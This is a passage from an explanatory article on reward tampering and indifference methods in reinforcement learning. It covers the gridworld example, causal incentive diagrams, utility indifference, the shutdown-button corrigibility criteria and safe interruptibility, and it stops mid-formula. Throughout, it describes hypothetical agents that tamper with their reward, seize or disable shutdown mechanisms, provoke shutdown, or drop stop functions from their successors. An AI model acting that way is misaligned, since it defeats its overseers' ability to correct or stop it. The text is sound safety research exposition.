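# Separating an AI agent's incentives from its reward mechanism

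## Why an agent may interfere with its own reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a reward, a number it receives after each action. The designers set up the reward so that a program that collects a lot of it will also have done the intended task. But the reward is produced by a sensor, some code, or often a person who gives feedback, and these are part of the world the program acts on. A program that can interfere with them may be able to raise its reward without doing the task. AI safety researchers call this reward tampering. Since the late 2000s they have worked on designs under which a program gains nothing by it, and one family of these designs is called indifference methods.

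### Agents, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement learning*, the field's standard textbook, call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and delivers a reward. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state or, in some versions, after each history of observations and actions. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come before the end of the episode, which might be one play of a game or one trip through a maze. Since chance affects what happens, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes.

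A Markov decision process describes this formally. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier.

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside a robot's body. Their reason is that the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily", even if the agent knows exactly how the reward is computed. This convention works for stating a learning problem, but for a real robot or a program on a networked computer, it is an assumption that can be false. Placing the reward computation in the environment does not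 by itself protect it, because the agent's actions can change the environment.

### What produces the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and describes the parts of the reward process. These typically include an implemented reward function, usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, and sensors that supply the information. There may also be a way for a user to update the function. The process produces the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the one that would track the task the designers want. If S is the state at some step, θ the current setting of the reward function and θ* the setting the designers intend, the observed reward is R(S; θ) and the intended reward is R(S; θ*).

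In reward function tampering, an agent makes its reward diverge from the intended task by changing θ, the parameters of its reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its score directly. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to send itself one that keeps its reward at the maximum. Influencing the feedback that trains the reward function is also a form of tampering.

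Not all influence on the reward function is tampering. Designers who train a reward function on human feedback expect the agent's behavior to affect how that function changes. In Everitt and colleagues' definition, the user assumes, perhaps without saying so, that certain conditions will hold under which the implemented function will come to match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. Nobody can therefore identify tampering in a Markov decision process without first specifying which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are allowed.

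The agent can also leave the reward function alone and corrupt the information that goes into it, which is called reward input tampering. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination, and stop driving. Here too, some changes are legitimate, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. A change becomes tampering when it alters the relation between the world and the sensor reading beyond the range the designers had in mind. The extreme case is a "delusion box", which controls all the agent's inputs.

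Wireheading is an older, looser term for both kinds. It alludes to 1954 experiments by Olds and Milner, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through function tampering in a small gridworld, a board of square tiles on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The board holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. The intended task is to bring the diamond to the goal area and keep the rocks out. At each step the observed reward is

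R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and r are two reward parameters, each either +1 or −1. What makes the example useful is that the parameters are themselves tiles on the board. When the agent stands on one of them, its value flips. There is also a user tile, and a visit to it sets both parameters to their intended values, d = +1 and r = −1. At the start the values are wrong: the function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The designers rely on the agent to pass the user and get corrected. Their conditions are that it does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter tiles.

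The equation gives the reward per step for each setting and each way of filling the goal area:

| Parameters | Diamond only | Two rocks only | Diamond and two rocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As at the start (d = −1, r = +1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| After a visit to the user (d = +1, r = −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both at +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The row for a visit to the user also gives the intended reward, whatever the current parameter values are. So an agent that sets both parameters to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

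After visiting the user, the agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step. If it avoids the user and gathers rocks, it gets 2. Staying away from the person who would correct it already breaks one of the designers' conditions, so the agent can tamper without touching a parameter tile. If it also flips d, it gets 3.

The flip is worth the detour only if the episode lasts long enough. Suppose the agent needs 10 steps to get the two rocks in, or 20 steps to flip d and get the rocks and the diamond in, and ignore any reward earned along the way. Over 100 steps, the rocks alone bring 2 × 90 = 180 and the flip brings 3 × 80 = 240. Over 30 steps, the rocks alone bring 40 and the flip brings 30. Given enough time, the optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects the rocks and the diamond, as Everitt and colleagues describe. Agents designed to plan with their current reward function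 behave differently on the same board.

Claim 1 of "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" is that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. It therefore has no such goal to tamper if it cannot reach the reward function or would gain nothing by changing it. The paper gives the example of a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. Whether an agent acts on the goal also depends on its capabilities, and the paper judged in 2021 that most existing agents were not capable of serious tampering.

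That exception is narrower than it may look. An agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches a ceiling on the total reward, but below the ceiling it still gains from a shortcut. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a satiation signal with a provable cap on the return, and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, wireheaded it in both tasks. The agent did worse at the task with a signal it could fill by itself than with no signal at all. Two tasks are not many, but the result fits this reasoning.

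### Tampering and badly written rewards

An agent can also collect unintended reward without interfering with anything. Suppose the board had no user or parameter tiles but kept the faulty starting values. An agent that gathers rocks would then get 2 a step, exactly as the reward function specifies, although the intended reward is −2. This is usually called specification gaming or reward gaming. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behavior to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

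A better reward function prevents gaming but not tampering, as the same board shows. If the agent starts with the correct values, d = +1 and r = −1, the reward function is exactly the intended one. Honest work then brings 1 a step, but stepping on the rock parameter and pushing everything into the goal area still brings 3. Everitt and colleagues also state explicitly that their remedies for tampering leave open the problem of writing a good reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives this difference in remedies as the main reason for keeping the two problems apart. Gaming calls for more careful specification, whereas wireheading calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

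Researchers don't use these terms consistently. "Reward hacking" is the common umbrella term, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed reward signal and exploiting gaps in the learning environment, and calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy". *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists tampering as the most studied form of reward hacking and keeps the distinction between function and input tampering. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering when they introduce the term, but later call input tampering a variety of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function by giving it a false input. Input tampering is a borderline case, while function tampering is clearer because the agent changes the reward function itself.

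### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

The gridworld is small enough to solve by arithmetic. For larger systems, researchers use causal influence diagrams to find where an incentive can arise before they have any numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a graph with arrows and no loops. It has three kinds of nodes: decisions, utilities (what the agent maximizes) and everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

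In the gridworld diagram, several routes lead from the agent's first action to its later rewards. One goes through the next state of the board. The designers want the agent to use this route because the user cares about where the diamond is. Another goes through the reward parameters. The user doesn't benefit from the parameter values themselves, so any reward the agent gets through this route is worthless to the user.

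Everitt, Carey and colleagues make the idea of an incentive precise with a counterfactual. Take an optimal policy and keep what it does. Then change one thing only: give some variable X the value it would have had under another decision, and let that change run on to the utility. If the expected utility comes out different, and does so for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. With U for the utility, X(d′) for the value of X under a decision d′, and o for what the agent observes before deciding, the condition is

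E[U with X set to X(d′) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In the gridworld, one can treat the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. The best plan in a long episode flips d, pushes everything into the goal area and then earns 3 a step. If the pushing stayed the same but d had the value it has when the agent never steps on its tile, the reward would drop to −1 + 2 = 1 a step. Because the reward changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over d.

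This calculation needed numbers, but the path criterion needs only the arrows. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In either case the two sides of the condition are equal, so there is no incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also show that for any diagram with such a path, one can choose numbers that produce the incentive.

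A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't show that one is present. A path "admits" an incentive in the sense that some world with these arrows contains it, but the world at hand may not. Suppose someone removes both rocks from the board. The agent can still step on the rock parameter, and the parameter is still in the reward equation, so the path remains. But the parameter, r, now multiplies zero, so flipping it doesn't change the reward.

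Even a conclusion that an incentive is absent depends on the graph's arrows being correct. Every missing arrow is a claim that one thing does not affect another, and someone has to be able to know that. Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives and handles causal relations that change over time poorly. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) stresses that the method is purely descriptive. It identifies what an agent has an incentive to do in a given graph, but does not predict that a particular trained system will do it. The method also does not describe the agent's purposes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or suffer from control over the variable.

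Within those limits, a designer can use the criterion to decide which causal path to remove. Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply it to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Because posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make the user easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the system still has a reason to offer posts the user would like, since these raise the predicted clicks. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts.

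### Motive and barrier

A more obvious answer to tampering is to secure the reward process by running the reward function on a separate machine, encrypting it and guarding the sensors. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such measures to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. The reward process is also hard to defend because, for any real task of interest, determining whether the agent has finished takes a complicated mechanism that often includes people. This is an unproven engineering judgment, but the board illustrates the reasoning. If the designers put a wall around the parameter tiles, the agent could still get 3 a step by getting past it, so they must think of every way past the wall before the agent does.

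If an agent can change its reward function, it can also change any penalty for tampering written into that function, so the modified function might no longer penalize the agent for having modified it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lists this among the reasons why a reward can be impossible to enforce even when the designers know exactly what they want.

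A penalty that the agent cannot remove works better, but it has to exceed what the agent gains by interfering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to get the agent back to its task. In the illustrative episode of 100 steps, the flip earns 60 more reward than gathering rocks, so a single penalty of 50 would not deter it, and each step beyond 100 adds 1 to the gain.

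Some researchers therefore try to remove the agent's motive to tamper with its reward. If tampering does not raise the quantity the agent maximizes, becoming more capable does not give it a reason to tamper. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) claims that the indifference produced by the methods it collects would persist even in an agent much more capable than the people controlling it. This assumes that the agent maximizes the objective its designers gave it and that their model of its situation is right. Neither is guaranteed, so there is no reason yet to remove the barriers against tampering.

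Indifference has a precise sense here. Let some event happen with probability p, for instance that the reward function changes. Write V₁ for the agent's expected value if the event happens and V₀ for its expected value if it does not. Overall the agent expects

p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₀.

If V₁ and V₀ are equal, the sum does not depend on p, so the agent gains nothing by making the event more or less likely.

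The agent may still affect the event. Suppose the shortest way to the diamond leads across a parameter tile. An agent that is indifferent to the parameter has no reason to step on the tile or to avoid it, so it takes the shortest way and flips the value. The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes such side effects, so every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way even though the agent has no incentive to change it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that agents trained on the objective they propose may still systematically influence the part of the world that the agents have no incentive to control. Whether this influence is harmless depends on how easily side effects can damage that part of the world.

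## Corrective payments that make an agent indifferent to a change of goal

The oldest indifference method uses corrective payments. If an event would reduce the agent's reward, the designers add the lost amount back when the event happens. If the event would increase the reward, they subtract the gain. The agent then has no motive to stop the designers from shutting it down or giving it a new goal, or to provoke them into doing so.

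### The detonator

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose goals its makers don't fully understand. As a precaution, someone is ready to detonate explosives and destroy the AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would foresee this and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious, so the precaution would only add a step to its plan. Armstrong wanted to make the AI value being blown up as highly as not being blown up, while leaving its goals otherwise unchanged. Such an AI might still turn against its makers, but it would have no reason to disarm them first, and skipping that step would make its plan simpler and less likely to fail.

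The makers could try to do this directly, by giving destruction the same value as a successful defection. They would have to know how much the AI values a successful defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set that value very low. Armstrong's construction doesn't require this knowledge.

It starts from a utility function u, which assigns a number to every way the world could go, and an event X with two outcomes. With probability p, X = 1 and the explosives almost certainly go off. Otherwise X = 0. Take all the worlds that have the same history up to X and call this set E. E1 is the part of E in which X = 1, and E0 is the part in which X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by probability. The AI's new utility function v is the same as u everywhere except in E1, where

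v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 10 if X = 0 and 2 if X = 1. The correction is −2 + 10 = 8, so every world in E1 gains 8. If E1 consists of two equally likely worlds worth 0 and 4, they are now worth 8 and 12. Their average rises from 2 to 10, but the second is still better than the first by 4, so the AI ranks the worlds within E1 as it did before.

With the old function, the AI expects 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p. If p is 0.9, this is 2.8, and an action that lowers p to 0 adds 7.2. With the new function, the AI expects 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, whatever p is. Seizing the detonator no longer adds anything, and if it takes even a little effort, the AI does better not to seize it.

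The balance also has to hold as the AI learns more. All the worlds in E share the same past, so anything the AI observes before X rules out either all of them or none. Since the correction balances each such set separately, Armstrong can prove that the AI stays indifferent right up to X.

He recommends a quantum measurement for X, with the explosives wired to its result, because the probability of each result stays fixed. This also avoids a technical problem. If the AI found out that X = 0 was impossible, U(E0) would be an average over worlds with zero probability, and the AI would have to divide zero by zero.

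Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes the same arrangement with an off button. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event lets it through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers set the utility of each world in which the signal gets through to that of the matching world in which it is blocked. The AI then acts as if the signal were always blocked, although it has no false beliefs and the button nearly always works. If the designers adjusted the blocked worlds instead, the AI would act as if shutdown always succeeded. In either case, the AI has no motive to preserve the button. Armstrong points out that it may take the button apart if it needs the material, so the designers have to protect the button by other means.

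### From one goal to another

The same paper extends the method from shutdown to a change of goals, and Armstrong and O'Rourke later put it in a general form for agents that maximize reward. Suppose the designers want an agent to maximize a reward R up to time t and a different reward R′ from then on. Just after the change the agent gets a single corrective reward,

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most reward the agent could expect under R if R had stayed in force. V(R′) is the reward it expects under R′, given the policy it will actually follow. The agent's objective is R′ + C, where C is the corrective payment. The payment compensates the agent for any reward it would lose by the change and takes away any it would gain.

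Armstrong and O'Rourke prove in their Theorem 17 that this agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ after it. The second half is easier to prove. Once the change is over, C is in the past and no action can affect it, so maximizing R′ + C leads to the same actions as maximizing R′.

Before the change, the agent doesn't know what situation it will be in at time t, so it has to average over the possibilities. Writing E for that average, it expects

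E[R′] + E[V*(R)] − E[V(R′)].

V(R′) is the amount of R′ the agent will expect at the time of the change, given its situation then. Averaged over the possible situations, this equals what the agent expects now, so E[V(R′)] equals E[R′] and the two cancel. This leaves E[V*(R)], the expected reward under R if the agent followed its present policy until the change and then maximized R. The best policy for R maximizes this quantity, so until the change the agent plans as though R would last forever.

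Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a robot at a concert venue, where half the visitors are old enough to drink. The robot works at the door first. It can see whether a visitor looks like an adult, which is right two times out of three, and it gives out wristbands that say the wearer is over 18. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any wrong decision and takes 1 from the robot's reward for it. The robot could also ask for identification, but that costs it 1 each time. Later it serves at the bar, where it earns 1 for a drink given to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for a drink given to someone without. These are its expected rewards per visitor:

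| Policy at the door | Door | Bar | Sum | Total with corrective reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wristbands for visitors who look like adults | −0.0033 | 0.5 | 0.497 | −0.0033 |
| Wristbands for everyone | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | −0.005 |

If the robot maximizes the plain sum of its rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because each wristband lets it sell a drink later. A corrective reward at the change of jobs cancels the income from the bar, so the robot does better by giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

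The board with the rocks and the diamond gives a case closer to tampering. There, the agent avoided the user because a visit would replace a reward function that gives 2 a step for rocks with one that gives 1 a step for the diamond. Suppose the episode again lasts 100 steps, the visit takes no time, and the agent needs 10 steps to get either the rocks or the diamond into the goal area. The agent then gets 180 without a visit and 90 with one. A payment of 90 makes the two equal, and after the visit the agent brings in the diamond. The designers also have to deal with the agent that flips the diamond parameter and gets 240. If they apply the same formula to that change, the agent gets at most the 180 it could have had from the rocks. But they then need a payment for every change, including the ones they never intended, and a mechanism within the reward process to detect each change and calculate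 the payment.

The two values also have to be the agent's own estimates. If the agent expects 10 from its old goal but the designers compensate it as though it expected 7, it still expects to lose 3 from the change and has a reason to resist. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore specify that when the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designers must compute everything using the agent's model.

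The smooth transition has a drawback even when everything works. Armstrong (2015) considers an agent that can either do something now that is worth *a* under its current goal, or wait and do something worth *b*. The agent knows that its goal will change before the wait is over. If *b* is greater than *a*, it still waits, and does neither. An agent that took the coming change into account would have chosen the first option.

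In *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, Armstrong (2017) observes that the same difference in expected value also gives the right payment for a change of policy, and that this payment is zero for off-policy learning algorithms.

### Keeping the payment in place

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the payment in their own construction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it wouldn't expect to gain or lose anything. In the earlier example, a change of goal leaves the agent with 2 + 8 = 10 when the payment is included. The agent would also expect 10 if it could get rid of the whole arrangement and carry on with the old goal, so its objective gives it no reason to keep the arrangement.

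They fix this by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so the payment becomes V*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′) for some small ε. With ε = 0.01, the payment is 10 − 0.99 × 2 = 8.02, and the agent now expects 10.02 if it keeps the arrangement and 10 if it doesn't. They expect the agent will probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

The repair gives the agent back a fraction ε of its future reward, which also restores a fraction of the old motive, so ε has to be small. How small depends on the case. In the concert example, ε must be below 1/297, so 0.01 is too large. At that value, giving wristbands by appearance yields −0.0033 + 0.01 × 0.5, about 0.0017, while giving them to everyone yields about 0.005, so the robot goes back to giving them to everyone. The repair also works only if the agent expects a positive reward from the new goal, since otherwise the extra term is a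 loss. If the agent can influence whether the change happens, the bonus of 0.02 gives it a slight reason to bring the change about.

The problem is more serious if the agent can rewrite itself. Armstrong (2010) treats the correction as a filter that takes in a utility function and returns one that is indifferent to X. Applying the filter again changes nothing, because both sides are already worth 10 after the first pass. He finds it plausible that an AI with a filtered utility function would only ever replace it with another filtered one, unless it had an outside reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up every AI with such a function. But he warns that this does not follow automatically. The AI might, for instance, raise the value of defection in worlds where X never happens, which the filter doesn't affect.

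### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested the method against a list of requirements. By their definition, a corrigible AI system goes along with whatever its creators consider a correction, although a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. As a small model of the problem, they take an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. It has a normal utility function for the case without a press, and a second one that rewards a safe shutdown. The task is to combine the two so that the result satisfies five criteria:

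| Criterion | Does utility indifference satisfy it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button | Yes |
| 2. It has no incentive to prevent a press | No |
| 3. It has no incentive to cause a press | No |
| 4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | No |
| 5. Otherwise it maximizes its normal utility function | Yes, with a reservation |

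The simplest combination gives shutdown a fixed value. Suppose normal operation is worth 10. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 50, the agent will try to get itself shut down, and if it can't reach the button, it may do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. A value of exactly 10 would balance the two, but only until the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins the lottery and has much more to lose from a shutdown.

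Soares and colleagues therefore use a variant of Armstrong's correction that depends on the agent's first action, a. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

This term doesn't depend on the second action, so after someone presses the button, the agent maximizes its shutdown utility and criterion 1 holds. When the agent chooses the first action, the shutdown terms cancel as they do in Theorem 17, so it behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes its normal utility and is certain that nobody will press the button. In this sense, it satisfies criterion 5.

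The problem with successors comes from the same cancellation. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the software stop the machines when someone presses the button takes a little more work. Suppose the project is worth 9 with this feature and 10 without it, and a press is worth 0 in shutdown utility if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. The correction is 9 − 0 = 9 with the feature and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 without it. After a press, the agent therefore ends up with 0 + 9 = 9 with the feature and −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 without it. It leaves the feature out, and would do so however large the penalty and however small the saving in work.

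Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the argument to the agent's own code. An agent that can modify itself won't keep its shutdown function, because an equal increase in the payment offsets any utility it loses by dropping the function if the button is pressed. The article attributes this to the payment formula, which subtracts the shutdown utility. Leaving future recalculations of the payment out of the utility function doesn't help either, because the agent would then disapprove of its future versions, which will use a different figure.

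It is hard to see how a better formula could avoid this. An agent that cares only about its normal goal would leave the stop function out, and criterion 5, read strictly, requires the corrigible agent to behave like that agent until someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues recognize this tension between criteria 4 and 5 and ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behavior, but they don't settle on an answer. Giving that behavior absolute priority would also be wrong, since the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

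Sources differ on whether Armstrong's own version has this defect. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, write that it avoids the problem with successors. In his own paper of the same year, Armstrong writes that the agent may not be motivated to preserve the mechanism that updates its values and could create subagents without one, though a small tweak might resolve this. His formula supports the more cautious statement, because it subtracts the expected value of the new goal in the same way, and he proves that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only that goal. He also accepts that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, though it may still be undesirable.

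Koen Holtman, who has worked on corrigible designs himself, thinks instead that *Corrigibility* describes one failed attempt, and that Armstrong's later design with a co-author is correct and meets the criteria, though only for a particular case. Theorem 17 is correct for what it covers, but before the change, the agent it describes has no reason to preserve its ability to serve the new goal. The fourth criterion can therefore hold only where the agent cannot gain by losing that ability.

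### What to compare a press with

The violations of criteria 2 and 3 have a different cause. The payment is supposed to give the agent what it would have had without a press, which can be calculated in more than one way. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* distinguishes an evidential counterfactual, which is ordinary conditioning on an event, from a causal one, in which the event is imagined to be set by an outside intervention.

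The correction in *Corrigibility* is evidential. It uses the average utility over the cases in which no press occurs, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays untouched only after heads, so the average over the cases without a press is 10. After a press, a payment brings the agent up to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down in half of all cases. Conversely, if an arm already pressed the button after heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

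The same calculation applies however unlikely the good outcome is. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket for 1 that has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000, and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The ticket has won in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent values the plan at 999. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite a 2014 analysis by Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, who called such an arrangement an infinite improbability drive. The agent acts as if it could make an unlikely event happen by arranging to be shut down whenever the event doesn't occur.

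The same incentive becomes dangerous when people take the place of the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to acting destructively whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers will press the button. If it expects them to shut it down after news it considers very good, it has an incentive to change their tendency to do so.

Giving a button press a fixed weight doesn't remove the AI's incentive to control the button. In an example from Arbital, an AI always gives 75% of the weight to its normal utility in worlds without a press and 25% to its shutdown utility in worlds with one, whatever the real probabilities are. Suppose an asteroid is 99% certain to hit the Earth. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The worlds without a press then contain no impact and still get 75% of the weight, even though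 the asteroid is as likely to hit as before.

Armstrong's random event on the wire avoids this problem. *All the indifference designs*, which collects the proposals, classes it as a causal counterfactual. The agent compares a press that works with a press that the random event has blocked, and everything before that event is the same in both cases. If the arm presses the button after tails, the agent compares the result with a blocked signal after tails, which is worth 0, so it gains nothing from the arm.

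But a blocked signal is different from no press at all. People who have tried to stop the agent and seen that they can't are likely to behave very differently from people who have decided to let it continue. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, but after a failed press the alarmed operators would cut the power, which leaves it with 3. The correction then raises the value of a successful shutdown to 3, so the agent is indifferent to whether the signal gets through. But it still loses 7 if someone presses the button, so it has a motive to keep people from pressing it.

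This agent also makes bad bets. Soares and colleagues object that it acts as if it had incorrect beliefs. Suppose the random event blocks one signal in a million, and after a press someone offers the agent a bet in which it gains 1 if the event blocks the signal and loses everything it owns if the signal gets through. The correction makes the second outcome as good as the first, so the agent accepts, and it loses 999,999 times in a million. Other people may notice the agent's peculiar odds and offer it exactly these bets, so such bets may not be rare even though they have to depend on this one event.

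Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a different causal rule, which Arbital describes. When the agent evaluates the case without a press, it imagines that an outside intervention has set the button to "not pressed" and cut the button's link to whatever normally causes a press. The coin then stays at even odds whether or not there is an arm, so the agent has no incentive to build one. However, the cut also removes information the agent needs. If people usually press the button because the building is on fire, an agent planning for a press under this rule will assume the building is probably not burning. Arbital also reports an unproven suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a very low probability. Soares and colleagues also thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but they considered the problem with successors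 harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### Several agents

A correction for one agent doesn't cover the effects of its actions on others. *Indifference*, a post that uses a formalism by its author and Henrik Åslund, describes two self-driving cars preparing for a race on a warm track by practicing on a cold one, where ice sometimes forms. If a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. The first car learns to push the second onto the ice. The second car is compensated, so it loses nothing, and the first car wins the race.

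If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and the cars are evenly matched, each car's expected reward is 0.5. If the controllers brake the second car, the first car's expected reward rises to 1 and the second's falls to 0. The post's solution is to correct both cars' rewards when either car is interrupted, adding to each its expected reward without the interruption minus its expected reward with it. This subtracts 0.5 from the first car's reward and adds 0.5 to the second's, so each again has an expected reward of 0.5 and neither gains from the ice.

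To set these payments, the designers have to know a good deal about every agent involved and what each would do at its best. A commenter on the post objected that agents who join later could undo the indifference. For example, if a third, equally good car enters the race, each car's expected reward drops to 1/3, but the payments still assume two cars. The second car now gets 0.5 when the controllers brake it and only 1/3 when it races, so it has a reason to drive onto the ice.

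## Agents that plan as if their reward function will not change

Compensating an agent for a change works only if someone calculates how much reward the agent would lose and gives it exactly that amount. Another approach is to have the agent plan as though nobody will ever interrupt it or replace its reward function. Such an agent has no reason to prevent either, so nobody has to compensate it.

### Safe interruptibility

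*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot learns about these interruptions as if they were part of its task, so a trip outside earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. This gives the robot more reason to stay in and sort, although its designers consider fetching more important.

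In their framework, an interruption leaves the agent's observations and rewards alone and temporarily replaces its policy. The designers specify a function I, which determines whether to interrupt after a given history, and an interruption policy, which might make a robot step back from a cliff. A number θ between 0 and 1 is the probability that an interruption takes effect once someone has pressed the button. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is

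θ × I × (probability of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (probability of a under π).

θ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. But it has to approach 1 over time, so that the agent ends up obeying nearly every press.

The definition of safe interruptibility supposes that an agent learns while people interrupt it until some time t, then compares two continuations from that point without further interruptions. One follows the best possible policy and the other follows the agent's policy, π. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every function I and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ approaching 1 makes the difference in value between the two continuations shrink to zero. A weaker version only requires the average difference over time to shrink to zero. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility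 for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the agent as learning a policy that would gather rewards optimally "if no interruptions were to occur again".

This describes only the long run, so an agent early in training may still be biased against interruptions. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the definition doesn't specify how it affects the agent's incentives.

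### One override, two updates

Orseau and Armstrong give a two-state example of an agent that fails the definition. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, action a earns 1, but a person may step in and make the agent take b, which earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier.

Without interruptions, an agent that always takes action a gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the person steps in at least half the time, the second reward averages at most 0.5, so the agent gets at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent that stays in state 1 and always takes action b gets 1.8 and is never interrupted. An agent that counts the interruptions when maximizing its reward will therefore stay in state 1. Its policy would still be worth 1.8 if the interruptions stopped, so it would always fall 0.2 short of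 the best policy, which is worth 2.

Whether a learning agent ends up like this depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward a target. With reward r, discount factor γ and next state s′, the targets are

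Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

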